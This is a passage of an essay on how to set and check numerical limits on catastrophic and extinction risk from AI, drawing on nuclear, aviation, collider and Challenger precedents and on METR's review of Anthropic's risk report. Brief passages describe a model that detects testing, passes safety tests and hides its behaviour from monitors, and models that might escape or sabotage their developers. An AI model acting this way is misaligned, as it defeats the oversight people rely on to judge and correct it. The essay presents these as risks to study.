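In most industries, a company compares its estimated risk with the limit and adds safeguards until the risk is low enough. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend using the limit mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards.

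In an invented example, a regulator decides that AI may add at most 100 in a million to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts believe that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the chance without AI is about 20 in a million. The limit allows this to rise to 120 in a million, or 6 in a million for each group. The capability threshold should therefore be the point at which a model would make a group six times as likely to succeed, and evaluators can design tests for that amount of help. If the analysts learned that 200 groups were trying, the threshold would fall to one and a half times as likely.

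The example also shows what a developer misses by setting capability thresholds without a risk limit. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. The companies' thresholds for biology and cyberattacks might therefore correspond to very different levels of risk.

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit to inform decisions, not to settle them. If a model exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but a company under commercial pressure can argue its way past an advisory limit much more easily than past a binding one, which weakens one of the main reasons for having a limit.

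### Other industries' limits at eight billion deaths

Most regulators appear to have chosen their risk limits by copying other industries or countries. For an AI system that might kill all 8 billion people, this method gives very different limits depending on what one copies.

HSE's upper limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk is the same as the chance of the event, so this limit would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year. HSE's limit for large industrial accidents is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths. Making it stricter in proportion to the number of deaths gives

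1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 1 in 10¹² a year. The Dutch line starts at 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 or more deaths and falls with the square of the death toll:

1/100,000 × (10/8,000,000,000)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³,

or about 1 in 10²³ a year.

| Criterion | Yearly limit on extinction | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, individual risk to the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
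| HSE, large accidents (slope −1) | about 1 in 10¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch, large accidents (slope −2) | about 1 in 10²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

Both British figures come from the same regulator, but one is 80 million times stricter than the other. Limits of the same type usually differ much less between industries. For individual risk, many regulators use one in a million a year. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people, ten times looser than HSE's line for industrial sites. Extended to extinction, it would be about 1 in 10¹¹ a year. The widest gap that Koessler and colleagues report is between that British limit and a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths. The slope has a much larger effect, and the Dutch result is 80 billion times stricter than the result from HSE's limit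 for large accidents.

All three criteria work badly here because nobody designed them for extinction. The individual limit works for a factory because few people live next to it. If 200 neighbours were exposed to the maximum risk, the factory would cause 0.02 expected deaths a year, but the same limit applied to the whole world would allow 800,000 a year. The lines for large accidents can instead be too strict, because extending them this far magnifies small differences in slope. If HSE's line had a slope of −1.2, matching the mild risk aversion that the NRC's advisers proposed in 1980, the limit would be 44 times stricter. A limit of 1 in 10²³ a year is in practice a ban, since it allows an average of one catastrophe in trillions of times the age of the universe.

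Limits can also mislead when they use different units of time. Aviation's one in a billion applies to each hour of flight and HSE's 1 in 10,000 to each year, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. An AI system that ran all year at aviation's hourly risk would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

One can judge some risks without choosing between the criteria. Even if Amodei's lowest figure, 10%, were spread evenly over a century, it would come to about 0.1% a year, ten times the loosest limit in the table.

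### The collider debate

The closest precedent for a limit on extinction risk is the argument over the Brookhaven collider, whose safety was reviewed in 1999 by Brookhaven's own panel and a group at CERN. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the Brookhaven panel concluded that theory "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and that the empirical evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous outcome. Kent left the theory aside and asked whether the empirical evidence would be reassuring enough by itself.

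His test was whether people would go ahead if they knew the true risk was as high as the upper bound. After the panel refined its calculations, its weakest bound was a risk of 1 in 100,000 over ten years. That meant up to 60,000 expected deaths, 500 times the CERN group's 120. Keeping expected deaths below one required a risk under about 1 in 6 billion. Only the panel's most optimistic bound was that low, at roughly an eighth of an expected death. The panel also admitted in its revised paper that the hypothetical matter might have properties that would invalidate all of these bounds, as Kent (2000) notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

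To find a limit consistent with existing policy, Kent turned to British rules for disposing of radioactive waste. He took them to forbid a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that would kill about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, this becomes

10⁻⁶ × 5/6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

He thought an acceptable risk should be well below that. His calculation uses the same proportional scaling as the extended HSE line but starts from a much stricter rule.

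Kent also tried counting future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit becomes 10⁻²² a year. This result is close to the Dutch one, although the Dutch slope reflects an aversion to large accidents and doesn't count future people. Kent called this step "controversial in all sorts of ways".

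He conceded that a calculation including benefits might show that even a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is too strict. A discovery at the collider might have a small chance of saving many future lives, and that chance could exceed 10⁻¹⁵. The concession matters more for AI, whose supporters expect much larger benefits.

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Humanity might survive such an impact, so the natural risk of extinction is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year.

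Kent disagreed with this test, though he thought many reasonable people accepted it. The existence of one danger does not justify adding another that people could avoid. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year without their consent, few people would accept the defense that everyone dies of something. The natural risk may also not be fixed, since people may be able to deflect an asteroid. The test is still useful as a minimum standard, because a developer whose system is much more dangerous than asteroids cannot claim that its risk is insignificant compared with ordinary natural hazards.

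### How small risks add up

A limit on each release does not limit the total. If every release carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 35 releases is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

The CERN group overlooked this effect. They took their bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years to mean that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years, so if the risk were at the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

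The 51% figure is calculated by treating the risk from each release as independent. If the only danger were a single flaw shared by every model, either the first release would be fatal or none would, and the total risk would stay at 2%. Successive models share some weaknesses, but more capable ones bring new dangers, so the total probably falls between 2% and 51%.

A yearly risk budget would cap the combined risk from all of a company's models over twelve months, however often it released them, but the total risk could still grow with the number of companies. Ten companies that each stayed within a budget of 1 in 10,000 a year could together create a risk of 1 in 1,000. To control the total, a regulator would have to set a budget for the whole industry and divide it up, much as aviation regulators divide the permitted accident rate among about a hundred possible failures. If five companies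 each made four major releases a year, an industry-wide budget of 1 in 100 million a year, split equally, would allow a risk of 1 in 2 billion per release.

Equal shares would be simple but wasteful, since a model for medical research would get no more of the budget than a trivial product. A regulator could give the most valuable projects larger shares, which would let benefits influence who may take a risk without raising the total. The regulator would also have to count models already in use, including those a company uses only internally. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, would use up part of the budget every year because nobody can recall them. Models from countries outside the regulator's control would also use up part of it, so an industry-wide budget for extinction risk needs international agreement to work fully.

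### Marginal risk and rising baselines

Many AI developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. Criminals already attack computer networks, and it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal limits for such dangers, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill many more people. Marginal risk is less helpful for a loss of control over AI, because AI itself creates that danger.

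The result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. A baseline that includes recent AI rises with every release. Suppose that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack without AI is 0.5%, and that the limit allows each new model to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the risk with existing models. If ten successive models each add 0.1 points, all ten comply, but the total risk triples to 1.5%. If the baseline were fixed at 0.5%, the third model would exceed the limit.

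A marginal limit allows a little more risk each time, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" problem. It gets worse if developers may include models they expect rivals to release in the baseline, because each can then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless. European transport regulators have a related rule that prevents this gradual increase by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

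The best argument for a moving baseline is that blocking a model achieves nothing if equally dangerous ones are freely available. That may be true for a single release. Raman and colleagues reply that a moving baseline is a "slippery slope", especially for models with open weights. If a model turns out to be riskier than expected, a company that offers it only through its own servers can withdraw it. Open weights cannot be recalled, so a mistake in releasing them permanently raises the baseline for the next developer. A regulator could reasonably use marginal risk to compare individual releases, provided that it also limits total risk, measured against a fixed baseline.

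### Limits that people have proposed

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI safety work for failing to establish how much risk is acceptable. A few people have suggested numbers. The most prominent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where he said that the risk of extinction people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He also said that the risk should be comparable to that from asteroids or lower, which is essentially the asteroid test.

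In Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he also argues from nuclear power that if a meltdown is acceptable at 1 in 10 million a year, the risk of extinction must be limited to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports his figure for a meltdown as one in a million. Both meltdown figures are much stricter than the NRC's benchmark for severe core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year. The comparison is lenient on AI risk, because it sets the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than the limit for a meltdown, though extinction would kill vastly more people.

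Russell concludes that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Dividing a one-off 10% chance by a yearly limit of 1 in 100 million would give a factor of 10 million. His range is right if the 10% is spread over 10 to 100 years.

The table compares his limit with others, including two mentioned earlier. The death figures assume that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

| Proposal | Limit | Period | Expected deaths at the limit |
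|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | The whole development of AI | 160 million |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | One bomb test | 24,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million | Each year | 80 |
| Asteroid test, stricter figure | 1 in a billion | Each year | 8 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | Well below 1 in 10¹⁵ | Each year | Well below 0.00001 |

Russell's limit allows 80 expected deaths a year, which is within the range that the NRC's advisers attributed in 1980 to pollution from one large coal-fired power station. By that comparison, the limit is fairly permissive for a technology that affects the whole world. It is strict only compared with the risks that AI developers describe. Russell offers it as his judgment of what people would accept, and no public body has yet adopted it.

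Raman and colleagues instead define intolerable risks broadly, including severe discrimination and economic loss as well as mass death, and set most of their limits by capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses their threshold if it gives "substantially" more help than existing sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. They want a margin of safety, and suggest that a developer planning to release open weights might stop halfway to the level of a human expert. For some risks, crossing a threshold would only trigger stronger safeguards rather than a halt to work.

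They also hold that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit can justify them, so their position is close to the strong version of the principle. But they want regulators to weigh benefits against risks that are approaching the intolerable level, so in practice their scheme resembles HSE's. They would like their thresholds to include probabilities eventually, but their examples use letters in place of percentages, as in AI research that speeds up by y% and makes loss of control z% more likely. Their approach gives developers something to test now but doesn't settle how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear.

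There is more agreement about who should choose the number. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers cannot make this choice and companies should not certify themselves. It calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates. Standards bodies would then turn the agreed figures into enforceable technical rules.

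### Whether nuclear and aviation numbers transfer to AI

In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a workshop on thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris. People from nuclear power and aviation met experts from AI companies and research groups. In its account of the workshop, the OECD warns to "beware the analogy" between AI and those two industries. Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, and that there is little data on past incidents. It is also general-purpose, so it can cause harm in far more ways than a reactor or an aircraft.

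Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The history supports them. American law required adequate protection from reactors about two decades before anyone could quantify the danger, although numerical goals came only in 1986.

The reply is weaker against the point about general-purpose technology. An engineer can list the ways a reactor might release radiation, but nobody can list everything people might do with a frontier model. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by setting limits for only a few outcomes, such as extinction or an attack that kills thousands, and leaving other uses of AI to other rules. A limit on the risk of extinction applies equally to a chatbot and a research system, and a regulator can decide how unlikely a catastrophe should be without knowing how it would happen.

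Aviation regulators derived their limit from accident data, which AI regulators don't have. AI regulators could still choose a limit by comparing AI with other dangers, as Russell does, or by extending existing policy, as Kent did. Workshop participants warned that precise probabilities can hide the value judgments behind them. Ordinary people can take part in those judgments even if they can't calculate a model's risk.

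## Estimating the risk and comparing it with the limit

A limit is only useful if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. This is easy for car crashes because there are enough of them to count. Engineers can't do the same for a reactor that has never had a meltdown, so they break a meltdown into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, and then combine the probabilities.

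### How engineers estimate a rare disaster

Engineers use two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. An event tree starts from a mishap and works forward through everything that might stop it from becoming a disaster.

Take an invented reactor that needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down. It has two backup diesel generators, and either can run the pumps. According to maintenance records, each fails to start one time in 50. The fault tree for "no backup power" has two branches. The generators may both happen to fail, with a probability of

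0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

or one cause, such as a flood in the basement where they stand, may disable both. If the probability of such a shared failure is 0.001, the total is 0.0014.

The event tree then follows what happens after the plant loses its outside electricity supply, which it does about once in 20 years.

| Step | Probability of this step | Yearly chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
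| The plant loses outside power | | 1 in 20 |
| There is no backup power | 0.0014 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The crew cannot restore power before the core melts | 0.2 | 1 in 71,000 |
| The containment building fails | 0.1 | 1 in 710,000 |

The chance of a meltdown from this one sequence of events is well below the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year, but a real study adds up the chances from thousands of sequences.

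Most of the danger in the example comes from the flood. An analyst who forgot it would estimate the chance of a large release at 1 in 2.5 million. They would also think that adding a third generator made losing backup power 50 times less likely, when it would only lower the probability from 0.0014 to about 0.001. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima disabled nearly all of the plant's backup generators at once.

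### Two estimates that went wrong

In 1975 a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the first full study of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, for the NRC. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A summary for the public compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

Three years later a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. It also criticised how the team had treated failures with a shared cause, and doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team thought. A fire had already damaged several safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set their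 cables alight. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall figure as reliable.

The accident at Three Mile Island followed two months later. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error, the combination behind the accident, as major dangers, so the accident did not discredit the whole study. But it didn't settle whether the estimate of total risk was right either. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975 with one meltdown. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would still have been about one in five. Half a century of operation is too little to tell whether the estimate was correct or several times too low. The method was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk.

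The Space Shuttle estimates were worse. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the official inquiry's report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He observed that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

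The managers had no record of flights to support such a number. NASA argued in one document that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. NASA was assuming the Shuttle was as reliable as it needed to be. The range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, had instead counted failures of earlier rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

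He also looked at how managers had interpreted warnings. Hot gas had burned into the rubber seals of the booster rockets on several flights, once through a third of a seal's thickness, and managers called that a safety factor of three. But the design allowed for no burning, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood how the seals behaved.

*Challenger* was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and about 22% by the engineers'. A NASA reconstruction in 2011 put the risk of each early flight at around 1 in 10, so even the engineers were probably too optimistic.

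### The chance that the argument is wrong

Careful and honest analysts can also make mistakes that they don't notice. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a published estimate is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

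Suppose that a study finds a risk of one in a billion, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in its argument. If the argument is flawed, suppose that the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term, so a better calculation that reduced the first to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

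The second term depends on how dangerous the activity would be if the argument were wrong. The activity could still be safe, but to claim a risk near one in a billion, a company would need other evidence that the danger was only about one in a million even if its main argument was wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depended on them. Besides errors in the calculation, the background theory may be false or the model may leave something out. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being adequate, the whole argument has about a 97% chance of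 being adequate.

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small, though he may well have been right that the collider was safe.

If two independent arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The Brookhaven physicists had two such arguments, one from theory and one from the Moon's survival. Two arguments that share an assumption give much less protection, because both can fail if that assumption is wrong.

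The correction makes little difference to moderate probabilities. In one of Ord and colleagues' examples, it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It also applies to very high probabilities, so a critic who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should lower that figure to allow for mistakes.

### What AI researchers' probabilities mean

The best-known estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, often called "p(doom)", rather than results from fault trees, and they refer to different events. Most of the estimates below come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The survey figures come from MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil who now works for an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

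| Source | Probability | Event | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10 to 20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | The next decade |
| Survey of AI experts, 2023 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | None |

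Amodei's figure is the highest, but his event is also the broadest, so he may not be more worried about extinction than Hubinger. Hinton's lower figure is close to Hubinger's, but he gives no period, so nobody can convert it into a yearly risk. Averaging the four numbers would be meaningless. Some warnings are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", meaning better ways to make its goals match human ones. We can't infer from this how likely he thinks people are to build it that way.

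The survey shows how rough such judgements are. In one group of experts, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similar disaster by any route. In another group, the median was a 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, even though one route to disaster cannot be more likely than all routes combined.

These numbers therefore can't show that the risk is 10% rather than 3% or 30%, or how dangerous any particular model is. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". The people who give such estimates share many of the same arguments, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements would be. Some outsiders also suspect that the estimates are a form of marketing.

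These figures are still evidence that some well-informed insiders are far from confident that the risk is tiny. A developer whose head of safety research puts the probability of extinction above 10% cannot reasonably call the danger negligible without explaining why that person is wrong. But the figures cover everyone's AI over many years, and a regulator also needs to know the residual risk from one company's work. MIRI's article says its author knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of that risk.

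### Modelling AI risk step by step

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the reactor engineers' methods to AI. Analysts would first map the steps from a danger to a harm, then estimate the probability and severity of each path and state the range of uncertainty. Where there are no records, they would question experts in a structured way and check how accurate those experts usually are. Developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand.

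The main change from current practice concerns tests of what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues argue that such capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, so a test score is an input to an estimate and cannot replace it. Suppose that ten groups a year try to use a model to black out a region's electricity. The model's safeguards fail to stop one group in ten, and one in ten of the remaining groups gets into the grid's control systems. One such break-in out of 20 causes a blackout lasting weeks, and one long blackout in five kills at least 1,000 people. The expected number of these disasters is

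10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 a year,

or one in a thousand years. A test of the model's hacking skill would help with only one of the five numbers, the chance of getting into the control systems.

All five numbers are uncertain. If each could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined risk is likely to be within a factor of about 12 of the estimate, between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 86 a year. If the errors have a common cause, such as experts underestimating how quickly models improve, they all push the estimate in the same direction, and it could be off by a factor of 243, which widens the range to between 1 in 243,000 and about 1 in 4 a year.

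The method is harder to apply to the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Engineers design a reactor part by part, whereas developers train a model on data and can't fully explain how it works, so they have no blueprint from which to list the ways it could fail. Its safeguards may also fail together, much as one flood can disable two generators. A model that could recognise when it was being tested might pass every safety test and also hide its behaviour from monitoring software. The MIRI author adds that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without getting caught.

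Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, where regulators use probabilities but also demand firm guarantees against the worst events. Aviation regulators, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for frontier models, and Touzet and colleagues want more research on systems that could be proven safe.

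### Safety cases for training

Another way to organise evidence is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Someone therefore has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds.

In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea from releasing models to training them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Covering training makes sense because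 a model that could escape or sabotage its developer's work would be dangerous even before its release.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case also does not have to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They would use risk models as evidence within safety cases.

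A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The Shuttle's managers had also begun by assuming it was safe.

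### METR's check on Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the fullest argument of this kind that an AI company has made public. It sets out a chain of claims and rates each in words. Anthropic considers severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, "very unlikely". A reader cannot compare such words with a numerical limit without knowing what probabilities they stand for. On the UN climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%. In 1951 a group of American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but it later turned out that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

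Ratings given in words can still show a trend. An independent blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" within six months. Its rating of the risk from AI that speeds up AI research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating because models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

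METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the part of the report about automated research, having already reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR accepted that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. The evidence included a staff survey, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

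METR saw a private version of the August report and much other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR concluded that the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, and thought it plausible that AI had already doubled the earlier pace of progress, which was the company's own early warning threshold.

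*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the speedup had already exceeded the threshold of 2.

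METR's estimate is also uncertain. Most of its team judged that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

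Faster research is only one input to an estimate of catastrophic risk, so METR's criticism doesn't show that Anthropic's models were dangerous in July. METR's "low" is also consistent with Hubinger's 10%, because METR was judging models that existed this summer, while Hubinger was forecasting a decade in which he expects much more powerful ones.

### Who has to prove what

The night before *Challenger* launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued for a delay because they feared cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals. Normally they had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, as the company's head of engineering later testified, they found themselves trying to prove the boosters would fail. They couldn't, because no Shuttle had launched in such cold, and the company's managers approved the flight. Under the usual burden of proof, the same lack of data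 would have been a reason to wait.

Safety regulators mostly place the burden of proof on the company, as HSE does when an operator claims that a precaution would cost too much. There are good reasons to do the same with AI. The developer has the models and the data, and Anthropic's redactions show that even a critic with access may be able to publish little of the evidence. The developer also earns the money, and nobody can correct the mistake if it is wrong about extinction.

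The opposing argument is that nobody can prove a technology safe. An engineer would need about 300 million trials without a failure to show, by testing alone and with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100 million. A developer who had to prove that much could never launch, and people whom the technology might have saved would die. Critics can also propose new disaster scenarios faster than anyone can rule them out.

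*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* launch, considers two objections to relying on estimates of AI risk. The first is that AI, unlike engineering, has no objective probabilities. But the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and decision-makers often have to use rough, disputed judgements because they cannot avoid choosing. The second is the Pascalian worry about tiny chances of enormous losses. This hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities "are very far from tiny".

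A fair rule would divide the burden of proof between the critic and the developer. The critic would first have to give a credible account of how the disaster could happen and reasons to think its probability is above the limit, which would rule out invented disasters. The developer would then have to show that the risk is below the limit. Critics of frontier AI have met the first requirement more easily than most critics, because some developers agree with them.

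It is still hard to prove that a risk is very low, but that difficulty matters to where the limit should be set. If a legislature believes that the benefits justify a 1% risk, it can set the limit at 1% and ask the developer to show that the risk is no higher. Making critics prove the danger instead has the same effect as loosening the limit, without anyone having to admit it or choose a number.

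### When estimates differ enormously

Estimates of the chance of an AI disaster range from almost zero to near certainty. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the best-known sceptic, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01% and called it less likely than extinction by asteroid. A limit on risk may seem meaningless when estimates differ this much.

Whether an estimated range is useful depends on where the limit falls. In the blackout example, independent errors gave a range from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 86 a year. Both ends are above HSE's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, so further research on the exact figure would not change the conclusion. With shared errors, the range extended down to 1 in 243,000, so part of it was below the limit.

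The next table compares several estimates of the yearly risk of extinction with HSE's limit for individual risk to the public and with Stuart Russell's much stricter proposal.

| Estimate of extinction risk | Yearly risk | Against HSE's 1 in 10,000 | Against Russell's 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over the next decade | about 1 in 100 | 100 times over | 1 million times over |
| 10% over a century | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 times over | 100,000 times over |
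| 0.01% over a century | 1 in a million | 100 times under | 100 times over |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, but all of them exceed Russell's limit. Whether the risk exceeds HSE's limit depends on which estimate is used. The table leaves out anyone who takes LeCun's comparison with asteroids literally, because that person would put the risk within Russell's limit as well. Since some opinions fall below even this stricter limit, the fact that most estimates exceed it can't settle the matter on its own.

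Someone who is unsure whom to believe can still reach a conclusion. Suppose that a regulator gives Hubinger's view only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise assumes that there is no risk at all. Its own estimate is then

0.01 × 10% = 0.1% over the decade,

or about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is right at HSE's limit and 10,000 times over Russell's. To get below Russell's limit, the regulator would have to think there was less than a one in a million chance that Hubinger was right. Few people can justify that much confidence about a technology that nobody has built yet.

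This reasoning could give too much influence to anyone who offers a frightening estimate, so the regulator has to examine how people reached their estimates. The Shuttle figures differed by a factor of a thousand, and someone who chose a figure midway between them would have been badly wrong. One side had counted rocket failures, while the other had started from the answer it needed. LeCun and Hubinger have no comparable record of failures to count, but a regulator can still ask each of them for reasons that would hold even if their main argument contained an error.

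Comparing estimated risk with a limit works best for the whole effort to build superintelligence, where the estimates are high and the proposed limits are low. For a single model released this year, some estimates may well be above the limit and others below it. The result then depends on whether the regulator has decided in advance to use the average estimate or the upper end of the range.

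## What AI companies have said they will accept

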